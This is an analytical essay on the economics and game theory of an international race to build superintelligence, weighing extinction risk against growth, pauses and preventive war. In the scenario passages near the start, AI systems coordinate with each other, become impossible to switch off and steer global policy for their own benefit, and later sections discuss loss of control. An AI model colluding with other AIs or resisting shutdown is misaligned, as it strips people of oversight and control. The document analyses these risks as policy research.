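Most models of the race allow each country only three outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss or a shared catastrophe. Many real outcomes would fall between these, and a country's decision to race can depend on how it values them as well as how likely they are.

### Between victory and ruin

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures. Pavel and colleagues revised these after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, who were generally reluctant to describe the result as the United States simply "winning" or "losing". AGI strengthens the United States in two futures, strengthens its adversaries in two and weakens both in two. In the other two, AGI development stops. Pavel and colleagues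 chose the futures for their potential impact rather than their likelihood, so the even split doesn't show how likely each outcome is.

Some of these futures involve a partial loss of control. In "The AGI Coup", people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, which coordinate with each other and become too essential to switch off. Humanity survives, but the AIs determine much of global policy for their own benefit. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals as well as governments. No single AI takes over, but accidents and attacks wear down every state.

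How much influence people keep may depend on how many AIs there are. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result. If many survive, about a tenth of them would share human values, and people might keep some influence through alliances, as small states do. But a long war between the AIs could also kill people who had no part in it.

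AI can also do exactly what its owners want and still leave most people worse off. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AI helps governments find dissidents with near-perfect accuracy and replaces low-skilled workers with loyal machines. It also tells dictators the truth, which their advisers are often afraid to do.

At the milder end, AI progress could level off, as in one of the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), and first place might then bring only modest gains. Or both countries could prosper whichever one won, and the one that fell behind could still be much richer and healthier than it is today. Pavel and colleagues have no separate category for that result, because they sort futures by relative national power.

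### A lottery with five outcomes

A country can combine these possibilities by giving each one a value and a probability. In this invented example, 0 is the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence:

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | −100 | 10% | −10 |
| Partial loss of control, or rule by a small group | −30 | 10% | −3 |
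| Modest gains | +5 | 40% | +2 |
| Wide prosperity | +20 | 30% | +6 |
| Extraordinary abundance | +100 | 10% | +10 |

The average is +5, so building is better than not building. If the country values abundance at 40 instead of 100, the average falls to −1 and not building becomes better, although nothing about the technology has changed.

Small changes in the odds matter too. Moving 2.5 percentage points of probability from abundance to extinction brings the average down to 0, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely.

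Reducing the list to three outcomes can also reverse the choice. The average falls to −2 if a modeller counts the −30 outcome as ruin, but rises to +8.5 if the modeller counts it as a modest gain.

The values a country assigns to abundance and extinction imply how much risk it should accept. If it values abundance at 100 and extinction at −100, it should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction when abundance is the only other possible outcome. If it values abundance at 40 instead, it should accept no more than about 29%. The formula for this limit is W/(W + D), where W is the value of abundance and D is the size of the loss from extinction.

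### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. A journal published a version of the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). In Jones's models, a person who consumes an amount c gets a benefit of

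u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1.

Death has a value of 0, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, so that value has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, the value of life can never exceed ū.

Jones sets ū using the value Americans place on staying alive, which is about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times average annual consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, ū must be 7. Life today then has a value of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so a person who gambled their life on infinite consumption would be risking six units to gain one.

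In Jones's simpler model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but also has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If the risk is 1%, it should stop when that value reaches 10. The value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

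| γ | Time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and the value of life is already higher than that, so society should never run the AI, whichever of these values γ takes. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but when γ is 1, the difference between them determines whether society should run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

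Jones's other model is closer to a race, because the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
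| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of at most 7.1%. The limit would be about 14% if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. But ordinary growth would eventually bring them much of the same benefit, which halves the limit.

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists assume a γ above 1. A government that measures the prize in dollars counts every extra dollar equally, which amounts to setting γ at 0, so it will accept far more risk than most of Jones's figures support. But a government may also want power over its rivals, and Jones's model doesn't show that power loses its value as quickly as consumption does.

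### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra wealth has diminishing returns, but a longer life offsets the risk of extinction directly, because both affect how many years people can expect to live. In Jones's example, AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The model also discounts the future by a net 1% a year, so the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth adds only a few percentage points to that risk.

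Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the net discount rate to −0.45%, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives. If AI does extend them, it rises from 30% to 91%, because longer lives permanently increase the number of people alive in the model.

The 91% figure depends on comparing a world of long lives with one that never achieves them. If ordinary medicine would eventually extend lives as much, extinction would destroy those longer lives too, and the case for taking the risk would be much weaker.

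Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds safety progress made during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the pause results. In the corrected results, a pause is best in some cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying on the table but will still die of the disease. Bostrom considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%, since even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

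The limit on acceptable risk falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. Discounting lowers it too. In Jones's second model, 1,400-year lives and infinite consumption justify a risk of only about 50% when γ is 2, mostly because discounting gives little weight to the later centuries of a long life.

The arithmetic behind the 97% figure would also justify a plan certain to kill 96% of people if the rest lived for 1,400 years, because the average person would gain 16 years. Jones acknowledges a similar problem with his model, which treats a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse.

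Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait while researchers make AI safer, and he does not conclude that society should launch at once whenever the risk is below 97%. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, while about 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. At a risk of 50%, a year's delay lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which outweighs the deaths during that year. After about nine years, the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would then lower it by only 1.9 points, and waiting no longer helps people alive today.

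Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting hardly reduces the risk. Better medicine favours a later launch. Bostrom estimates that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. In many versions of his model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. In a race, a leader could pause without being overtaken only if its lead was longer than the pause or its rival waited too.

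Bostrom would also let test results affect the launch date. In the model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but passing a single test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading fits the paper's advice to hurry towards AGI but neglects the pause it recommends. A more basic limitation of the paper is that its model leaves out future generations. In an online version, Bostrom says he had planned to include an analysis focused on reducing existential risk, and warns that other factors would have to be considered before choosing a date.

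### Whose values count?

A surgical patient accepts a risk for themselves, but a country that launched superintelligence would be accepting it for everyone. People's interests differ, and Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to prefer an early launch. If safety research again removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, purely self-interested people should stop waiting at these points:

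| Years of life left | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 12 | 44% |
| 40 | 19% |
| 60 | 13% |

An elderly leader might therefore want to launch at a risk that most citizens would reject. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Safety research could then expose people to more risk. A leader who would tolerate a 20% risk would not launch a system with a 40% risk, but might launch it if researchers reduced the risk to 15%.

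The choice also depends on income. In Jones's simpler model, with γ at 2 and an annual risk of 2%, a person with average American consumption should reject the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it because extra consumption is worth more to them. A poor country could therefore accept the AI when a rich one would reject it, even if both agreed about the danger.

Counting future people usually favours delay. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a delay of a thousand years would use up only 0.1% of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points, although almost nobody alive today would see the benefits.

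Even if a country wins the race to superintelligence, most of its people may not benefit. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues consider that fear reasonable, but warn that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. A government that no longer needed workers, soldiers or honest officials would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

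This could reverse the choice in the lottery. Suppose there is an even chance that "abundance" means wealth for the rulers and an outcome of −30 for everyone else. The rulers' average is still +5, but an ordinary citizen's is −1.5. Citizens would then have reason to oppose the project unless they had legal and political protections that could last after it succeeded.

### How bad would a rival's victory be?

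Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who apply the thinking behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind a rival.

The size of the risk they would accept depends heavily on L, the value of a rival's safe win. Suppose a country values its own safe win at 20 and extinction at −100, and would otherwise face a certain and safe victory by its rival. The highest risk of extinction it should accept in order to win instead is (W − L)/(W + D):

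| Value of the rival's win (L) | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| +5 | 12.5% |
| −30 | 42% |
| −80 | 83% |

This is also the formula for enmity, so enmity can be understood as the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to turn a rival's safe win into its own. The limits are higher if the rival's project is dangerous too. A 20% risk of that project causing extinction would raise the first limit from 12.5% to 30%. A government that wrongly believed it was more careful than its rival could use this reasoning to justify a very dangerous project.

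People disagree about L partly because they expect different things from the rival. In "Authoritarian Advantage", where China gains most from AGI, the United States has high unemployment, slower growth and weaker alliances. These are serious losses, but China does not conquer the United States, and some of the harm comes from America's failure to manage automation. Someone who expects conquest would set L much lower.

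They may also disagree about how long the harm would last. Past dictatorships have fallen when rulers died, economies failed or soldiers changed sides, but AI could make some of these events less likely or less important. A participant in the online discussion *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* describes "permanent, total victory for my ideological enemies" as a bad end that people can easily imagine. Someone who cared about future generations might consider such a victory almost as bad as extinction if it were permanent. Extinction would be far worse than a victory that might end after a century, because nobody could recover from extinction.

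A fair comparison also needs a realistic estimate of what the country's own victory is worth. If a country has a 25% chance of falling under a domestic dictatorship after it wins, and it values that outcome at −30, the expected value of winning falls from 20 to 7.5. If it also values the rival's win at −30, the highest risk worth accepting falls from 42% to 35%.

### When higher rewards bring higher risks

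The lottery treats the probability of extinction as separate from the size of the best outcome. Jones argues that they probably rise together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards would also be more capable of destroying humanity. A country might therefore do best by stopping partway. In this invented example, extinction is again worth −100:

| What the country builds | Value if safe | Risk of extinction | Average value |
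|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI of today's kind | 10 | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| AGI | 25 | 5% | 18.8 |
| Superintelligence, if abundance is worth 40 | 40 | 20% | 12 |
| Superintelligence, if abundance is worth 100 | 100 | 20% | 60 |

If abundance is worth 40, building superintelligence is better than building nothing but worse than stopping at AGI. It becomes the best choice only if abundance is worth more than about 48. A model whose only options are building superintelligence and building nothing leaves out stopping at AGI, which is the best choice when abundance is worth 40.

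A government can also go wrong by revising its estimate of the prize but not the risk. Suppose it values a safe win at 20 and extinction at −100, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, for an average value of 8. It then learns that the technology will be more powerful than it thought, which doubles the prize to 40 and raises the risk to 25%. The average falls to 5, so building the technology is less attractive than before. If the government left its estimate of the risk at 10%, it would calculate an average of 26 and conclude that it had much more reason to build.

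## Does a shared risk of catastrophe slow a race by itself?

In most of the models above, countries choose between racing and restraint, but they can also choose when to deploy an AI or how fast to develop it. A shared danger gives both sides a reason to delay, but a country that delays alone is still exposed to its rival's AI. The danger slows the race by itself only if one side's delay also slows the other, or if that delay alone makes a disaster much less likely.

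### Why waiting can lose its value

An irreversible investment is often worth postponing. Suppose a project costs 10 and is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. Investing now has an expected payoff of 5. An investor who could learn the project's value by waiting a year would invest only in the good case, for an expected payoff of 10. If failure also caused a loss of 40, the expected payoff from investing now would fall to −15, but the payoff from waiting would still be 10. Economists call this reasoning real-options theory, because the right to invest later resembles a financial option.

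Suppose a rival would take the project at once if the investor waited. The investor would then get nothing, which is still better than the expected loss of 15 from going first, as long as failure would hurt only the rival. But if failure would hurt both, the investor expects to lose 20 by waiting and 15 by going first, so going first is better. Both would do better still if they waited to learn whether the project was good and one of them, chosen at random, invested only if it was. Each could then expect to gain 5.

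Tan cites a 2002 model by the economist Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty can lead both rivals to wait. But in that model, a failed project costs only the firm that invested in it.

### When the harm cancels out

Tan studies the moment at which one of two countries deploys AGI, in a sense of the term close to superintelligence. The leader deploys first and pays an investment cost, I. If the AI is safe, it is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. If it is not, which happens with probability p, both countries lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

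- Leader: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I
- Follower: (1 − p)SV − pD

The harm, pD, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − p)(1 − 2S)], however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

The harm still affects whether deployment is worthwhile at all, because the leader's own payoff is positive only when V is greater than (I + pD)/[(1 − p)(1 − S)]. When V is between these two values, the countries are in what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each would rather deploy than let its rival do so, but both would be better off if nobody did.

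For example, let p be 20%, D be 100, I be 4 and S be 0. Leading beats following once V is above 5, but deployment isn't worth its risk until V reaches 30. If V is 20, the leader expects −8 and the follower −20, compared with 0 each if neither deploys. Doubling D raises the top of this range from 30 to 55 and leaves the bottom at 5. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't change the value of V above which the countries deploy, but it makes deployment a mistake over a wider range of values.

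Giving the follower a larger share closes the region only when the division is nearly equal:

| Follower's share (S) | Leading beats following when V is above | Deployment is worth its risk when V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 30 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 37.5 |
| 40% | 25 | 50 |
| About 45% | 55 | 55 |

A small share actually makes the region slightly wider, because the leader keeps less of the prize and so needs a bigger one to justify the risk. The region disappears when S reaches pD/(I + 2pD), which approaches one half as D grows. (The condition that Tan prints for the region's existence is different, and does not follow from the two thresholds.)

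### Why would anyone deploy at a loss?

Mutual waiting is the obvious alternative for a country that expects −8 from deploying and 0 if both countries wait. Tan sets this option aside by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead if it can. The result comes from comparing the two payoffs at the moment of deployment, without modelling how the countries reached that point.

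The missing steps could run as follows. Suppose both countries expect V to rise until it passes 30. Each knows that the other will deploy then, so each would rather deploy first, when V is 29, for a payoff of −0.8 than follow for −20. But then each would rather deploy at 28, before the other does at 29, and the same reasoning continues down to 5, where leading and following are equally bad. But if V will never reach 30, neither country has a reason to deploy first, and mutual waiting can be stable. The game is then a stag hunt, as in the RAND model when the danger is high.

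Tan accepts that a leader could also wait until deployment was worth the risk if verification showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy.

The cancellation also requires catastrophe to be equally likely whichever country deploys. Suppose a country puts the risk from its own AI at 20% and the risk from its rival's at 30%. With V at 20, it expects −8 from leading and −30 from following. Even if V were 0, it would still deploy, because it would expect −24 from leading. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with D. Both countries can believe that the other's AI is riskier, although at least one must be wrong.

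By the same arithmetic, a country can be better off letting its rival win. If a lagging country could lead only by skipping so many tests that its risk of catastrophe rose to 40%, while its rival's stayed at 20%, it would expect a payoff of −32 from leading and −20 from following.

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would raise people's estimates of D, which cancels out. But such a disaster might also raise their estimates of p, which would have a small slowing effect. In the example, if p rose from 20% to 50%, the value at which leading beats following would rise from 5 to 8, because the prize would be less likely to materialise.

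A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out. Tan suggests that the leader post a bond that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. In the winner-take-all case, a penalty of 2D would stop anyone from deploying until V reached 55, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries combined. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty would still help, but no regulator could impose one on a superpower.

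Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals may race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff. In their model of companies, this happens when the market is above a critical size. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

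### The prize and the hazard externality

In Tan's model, a country can only deploy or wait. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lets companies choose their speed and separates two reasons they might go too fast.

Three identical companies compete during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

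The companies compete for commercial leadership, which accounts for half of the value at stake. They split the other half equally whoever wins, so less depends on winning than in a winner-take-all race. A company a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are tied.

Delay gives safety research more time, and in the model a year of that research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. But delay also means spending more time exposed to AI that is already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only add to the risk.

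Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. A total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. A month's delay that reduces the hazard by "1%" lowers the total by 0.01, for example from 1.39 to 1.38. Two forces determine how large that reduction must be before a company will accept the delay.

Most of a company's loss from delay comes from competition. A month's delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win. A rule that delayed all three companies by a month would lower each one's expected payoff by only 0.25%, since their chances of winning would stay the same.

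The hazard externality makes delay less rewarding for the company that chooses it. If one company slows down, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three did. All three benefit from that reduction, but only the company that slows down bears the loss from delay. If a delay loses the company 2.75%, delaying is worthwhile only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by three times as much, or 8.25%.

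These are the results with both forces, one force and neither:

| Forces at work | Hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

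The common rule is the single research budget that would be best for the three companies jointly. It cuts the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 0.06%. The takeoff still finishes in under six years because computing power doubles every six months. A milder rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most a year would lower the risk to 47%.

### Why the order of removal matters

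The common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Gan calculates how much of that reduction comes from removing each force, and the amounts depend on which force is removed first.

Removing both the contest and the externality lowers the risk from 75% to 6%. If the contest is removed first, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the reduction. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

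The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest makes a company's loss from delay 11 times as large, and the externality triples the benefit needed to offset that loss. Together they raise the required hazard reduction 33-fold, from 0.25% to 8.25%. Removing either force weakens the effect of the other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the increase.

The division also depends on how dangerous full speed is:

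| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the reduction if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality explains slightly more than half of the reduction on average. This is partly because Gan assumes in both cases that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that choice. When the danger is smaller, a weaker contest is enough. One company's loss from a month's delay falls from 2.75% to about 0.6%, of which the contest accounts for little more than half.

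An important weakness of this method is that it attributes to the contest any haste that the other forces can't explain. Companies might also hurry because they think the danger is small. Gan finds that if full speed carries a risk below about 12%, companies would choose at least the assumed speed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those figures aren't directly comparable, since they don't assume a race at full speed, but if a company believed them, its haste could be explained without a prize.

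The other inputs are assumptions too. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69-month result depends on those inputs and on how well safety research works. The finding that the contest matters more when removed first is less sensitive to the inputs. When Gan varies them one at a time, removing the contest first accounts for 69% to 96% of the reduction.

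### What would slow the companies down?

Publishing every discovery immediately would have the same effect as the common rule in Gan's model. All three companies would work from the same technology, so none could get ahead. This would also remove the externality, because a company that did less research would delay everyone's AI a little and reduce everyone's hazard in proportion. It would therefore face the same trade-off between delay and hazard as under a rule covering all three.

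This kind of openness means giving the capability away. Revealing only how capable each rival is can make a race more dangerous in the Armstrong model. In practice, publishers usually release their work after a delay, which gives them a head start, and companies keep some of their research private. Foreign rivals can use published work too. Gan's hazard covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, so the calculation leaves out criminals who might misuse a published system.

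One company acting alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% limit, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if all three adopted the limit. Most of the danger comes from the companies that are still racing, so even if one company shut down and the others carried on as before, the risk would be about 60%.

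A voluntary promise by all three companies would not last either, because each could gain by breaking it. More safety research helps, but the companies respond by speeding up. If each spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe would be 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers safety audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

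### When rivals can see each other slow down

The companies in Gan's model choose a research budget once and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms watch each other and decide when to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it already has, and the danger comes only from developing it further.

Suppose one firm has stopped, and further development would raise the other's profits by 20% a year. The second firm will also stop once the risk of catastrophe reaches 20% a year. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops first, its rival will follow. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, the race therefore ends by then, without any agreement. They still go at least as far as a monopolist would, and a larger reward for getting ahead makes them go further before stopping.

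Fudenberg and Koh reach this more hopeful conclusion than Tan because their firms can gain by stopping first. In Tan's model, a country that waits loses the prize to a rival that would have deployed anyway. If a decisive victory were only one step away, a firm in *Racing to Ruin* would also find it hard to stop, because that step would raise its profits enormously.

Some company leaders say they would stop if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

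In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the firms slow down and speed up again. In the earlier example, racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and they do better by keeping pace with safety research if the hazard from racing is above 5% a year. Suppose that 10% combines a 30% gain from a firm's own progress with a 20% loss from its rival's.

A leader faces a harder choice if its rival will never slow down. Slowing to the pace of safety research, which is half of full speed, reduces the leader's growth by 15 percentage points and avoids the danger only until the rival catches up. The leader will still slow down if the hazard is above 15%. Racing and keeping pace with safety research are therefore both stable when the hazard is between 5% and 15%.

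The width of this middle range comes from the rivalry. If a rival's progress did no harm, and a firm's own progress raised its profits by 10%, both limits would be 5%, so each firm would slow down at the same hazard whatever it expected its rival to do. The more one firm's gain is another's loss, the higher the hazard must be before a firm slows down without trusting its rival to do the same.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies often use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could race before its rival noticed. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 15% a year and the hazard is 6%, pacing lasts only if each sees the other's new models within about a year. If the hazard is 10%, pacing can survive a lag of almost six years, because a secret lead is worth less when racing for it is more dangerous. If the hazard is above 15%, pacing lasts however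 long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the lag.

### From companies to countries

In all of these models, rivals who fully understand a shared danger can still go faster than is good for them jointly. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether they race, while in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models a high enough hazard ends the race. The main reason for the difference is that Tan's rival goes ahead whatever the other side does, while a rival in Fudenberg and Koh's models can respond to the other side's choices.

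Tan writes about countries. Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, writes about companies that maximise profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. That race has only two main rivals, which reduces the pressure in Gan's model, but a losing country may keep less than a losing company. By Gan's formula, two companies that were each sure to keep a fifth of the total value would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by 5%. Two countries would require a reduction of 8% if the loser kept nothing, almost as much as the three companies.

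A government can impose a speed limit on its own companies, but not on a foreign rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan also tests restraint by the leading country alone. If that country adopted the 0.06% limit, its rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead at a constant pace, it would have to spend at least 0.85% of its computing power on capability research. The combined risk from both countries would then be 72%, compared with 80% if both raced at full speed. The lowest combined risk the leader could achieve at a constant pace while staying ahead would be 57%.

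A temporary pause by the leader does much better. The follower gets about 81% of its early progress by copying, and copying slows down as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. If the leader pauses for those 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause. The leader's pause achieves nearly as much as a joint pause of the same length because most of the danger comes from the leader's AI. This is not true of one company's restraint in a race between equals. But pausing alone uses up the leader's entire lead, and only a joint pause can safely continue for longer.

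These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it can then protect the world from the other country's AI. If the follower's project stays dangerous until its own takeoff is complete, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. A leading country therefore has a much stronger case for pausing alone if it expects to control what happens after its takeoff.

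Some domestic safety rules could backfire. Gan tests a limit on monthly risk that slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when its AI is most dangerous. The risk from the leader alone falls from 75% to 65%. But the follower nearly catches up while both countries have very powerful AI, and the combined risk rises from 80% to 97%. A rule that spread the delay over the whole takeoff would do better.

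When two countries are equally advanced, neither has a lead it can give up to slow down safely, so they need an agreement. Whether one can work depends on how close a cheater would be to dominance. With the payoffs and monitoring costs in Gan's main example, no agreement is possible if six months of secret progress at full speed would give a country a decisive lead. If it would take 12 months, an agreement could last about a year, and if 18 months, nearly two years.

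## Does a winner-take-all prize lead rivals to sabotage or war?

In the models so far, a country that is losing the race can only speed up, slow down or stop. In reality, it could also try to stop the leader by hacking its computers, cutting off its chips or bombing its data centres. Political scientists call an attack preventive when a country strikes because it expects to be weaker later. The worse it is to lose, the more reason the losing country has to attack, so a winner-take-all prize may be the most dangerous kind to pursue.

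### The Manhattan Trap

The title of *The Manhattan Trap* refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that supporters of such a project need:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this, and act rationally to protect their own survival.

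A country could tolerate second place if the first assumption were false, and its rivals would have no reason to race if the second were false. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same two assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

A winner-take-all prize could lead rivals to war. A superintelligence that gave the United States a decisive advantage would make the nuclear deterrents of China and Russia ineffective, so both would see the project as a threat to their survival. An all-out attack on the United States would be suicidal, but a rival might expect a limited attack to stay limited, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and it would have to act before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that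 fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the first assumption makes it more likely and more harmful. An AI that could overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it. To be decisive, it would also have to beat every other advanced AI, which suggests that its abilities had grown very quickly. Its developers would then have little time to replace control methods that had worked on weaker systems.

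The third risk is concentrated power. The company, project leader or security agency controlling the AI would have the same advantage over the country's own citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race also calls for speed and secrecy, so the public and its representatives would have little say in how the AI could be used.

Building superintelligence can still be the safer choice despite these dangers. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building is safer. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If building also carried more than about an 11% chance of an equally ruinous war, holding back would be safer.

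Katzke and Futerman model the race as a stag hunt. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0 if the row player's payoff comes first, but the text makes the intended game clear.) A country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The game includes the risk of war in the payoffs but gives neither country the option to attack, so it cannot show when a losing country would use force.

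### A secret lead, a close race or a smaller prize

The paper considers three ways to race without provoking an attack. The rival might be unaware of what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to beat it. This objection applies only to people who want to race out of fear. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake could still race against unaware rivals.

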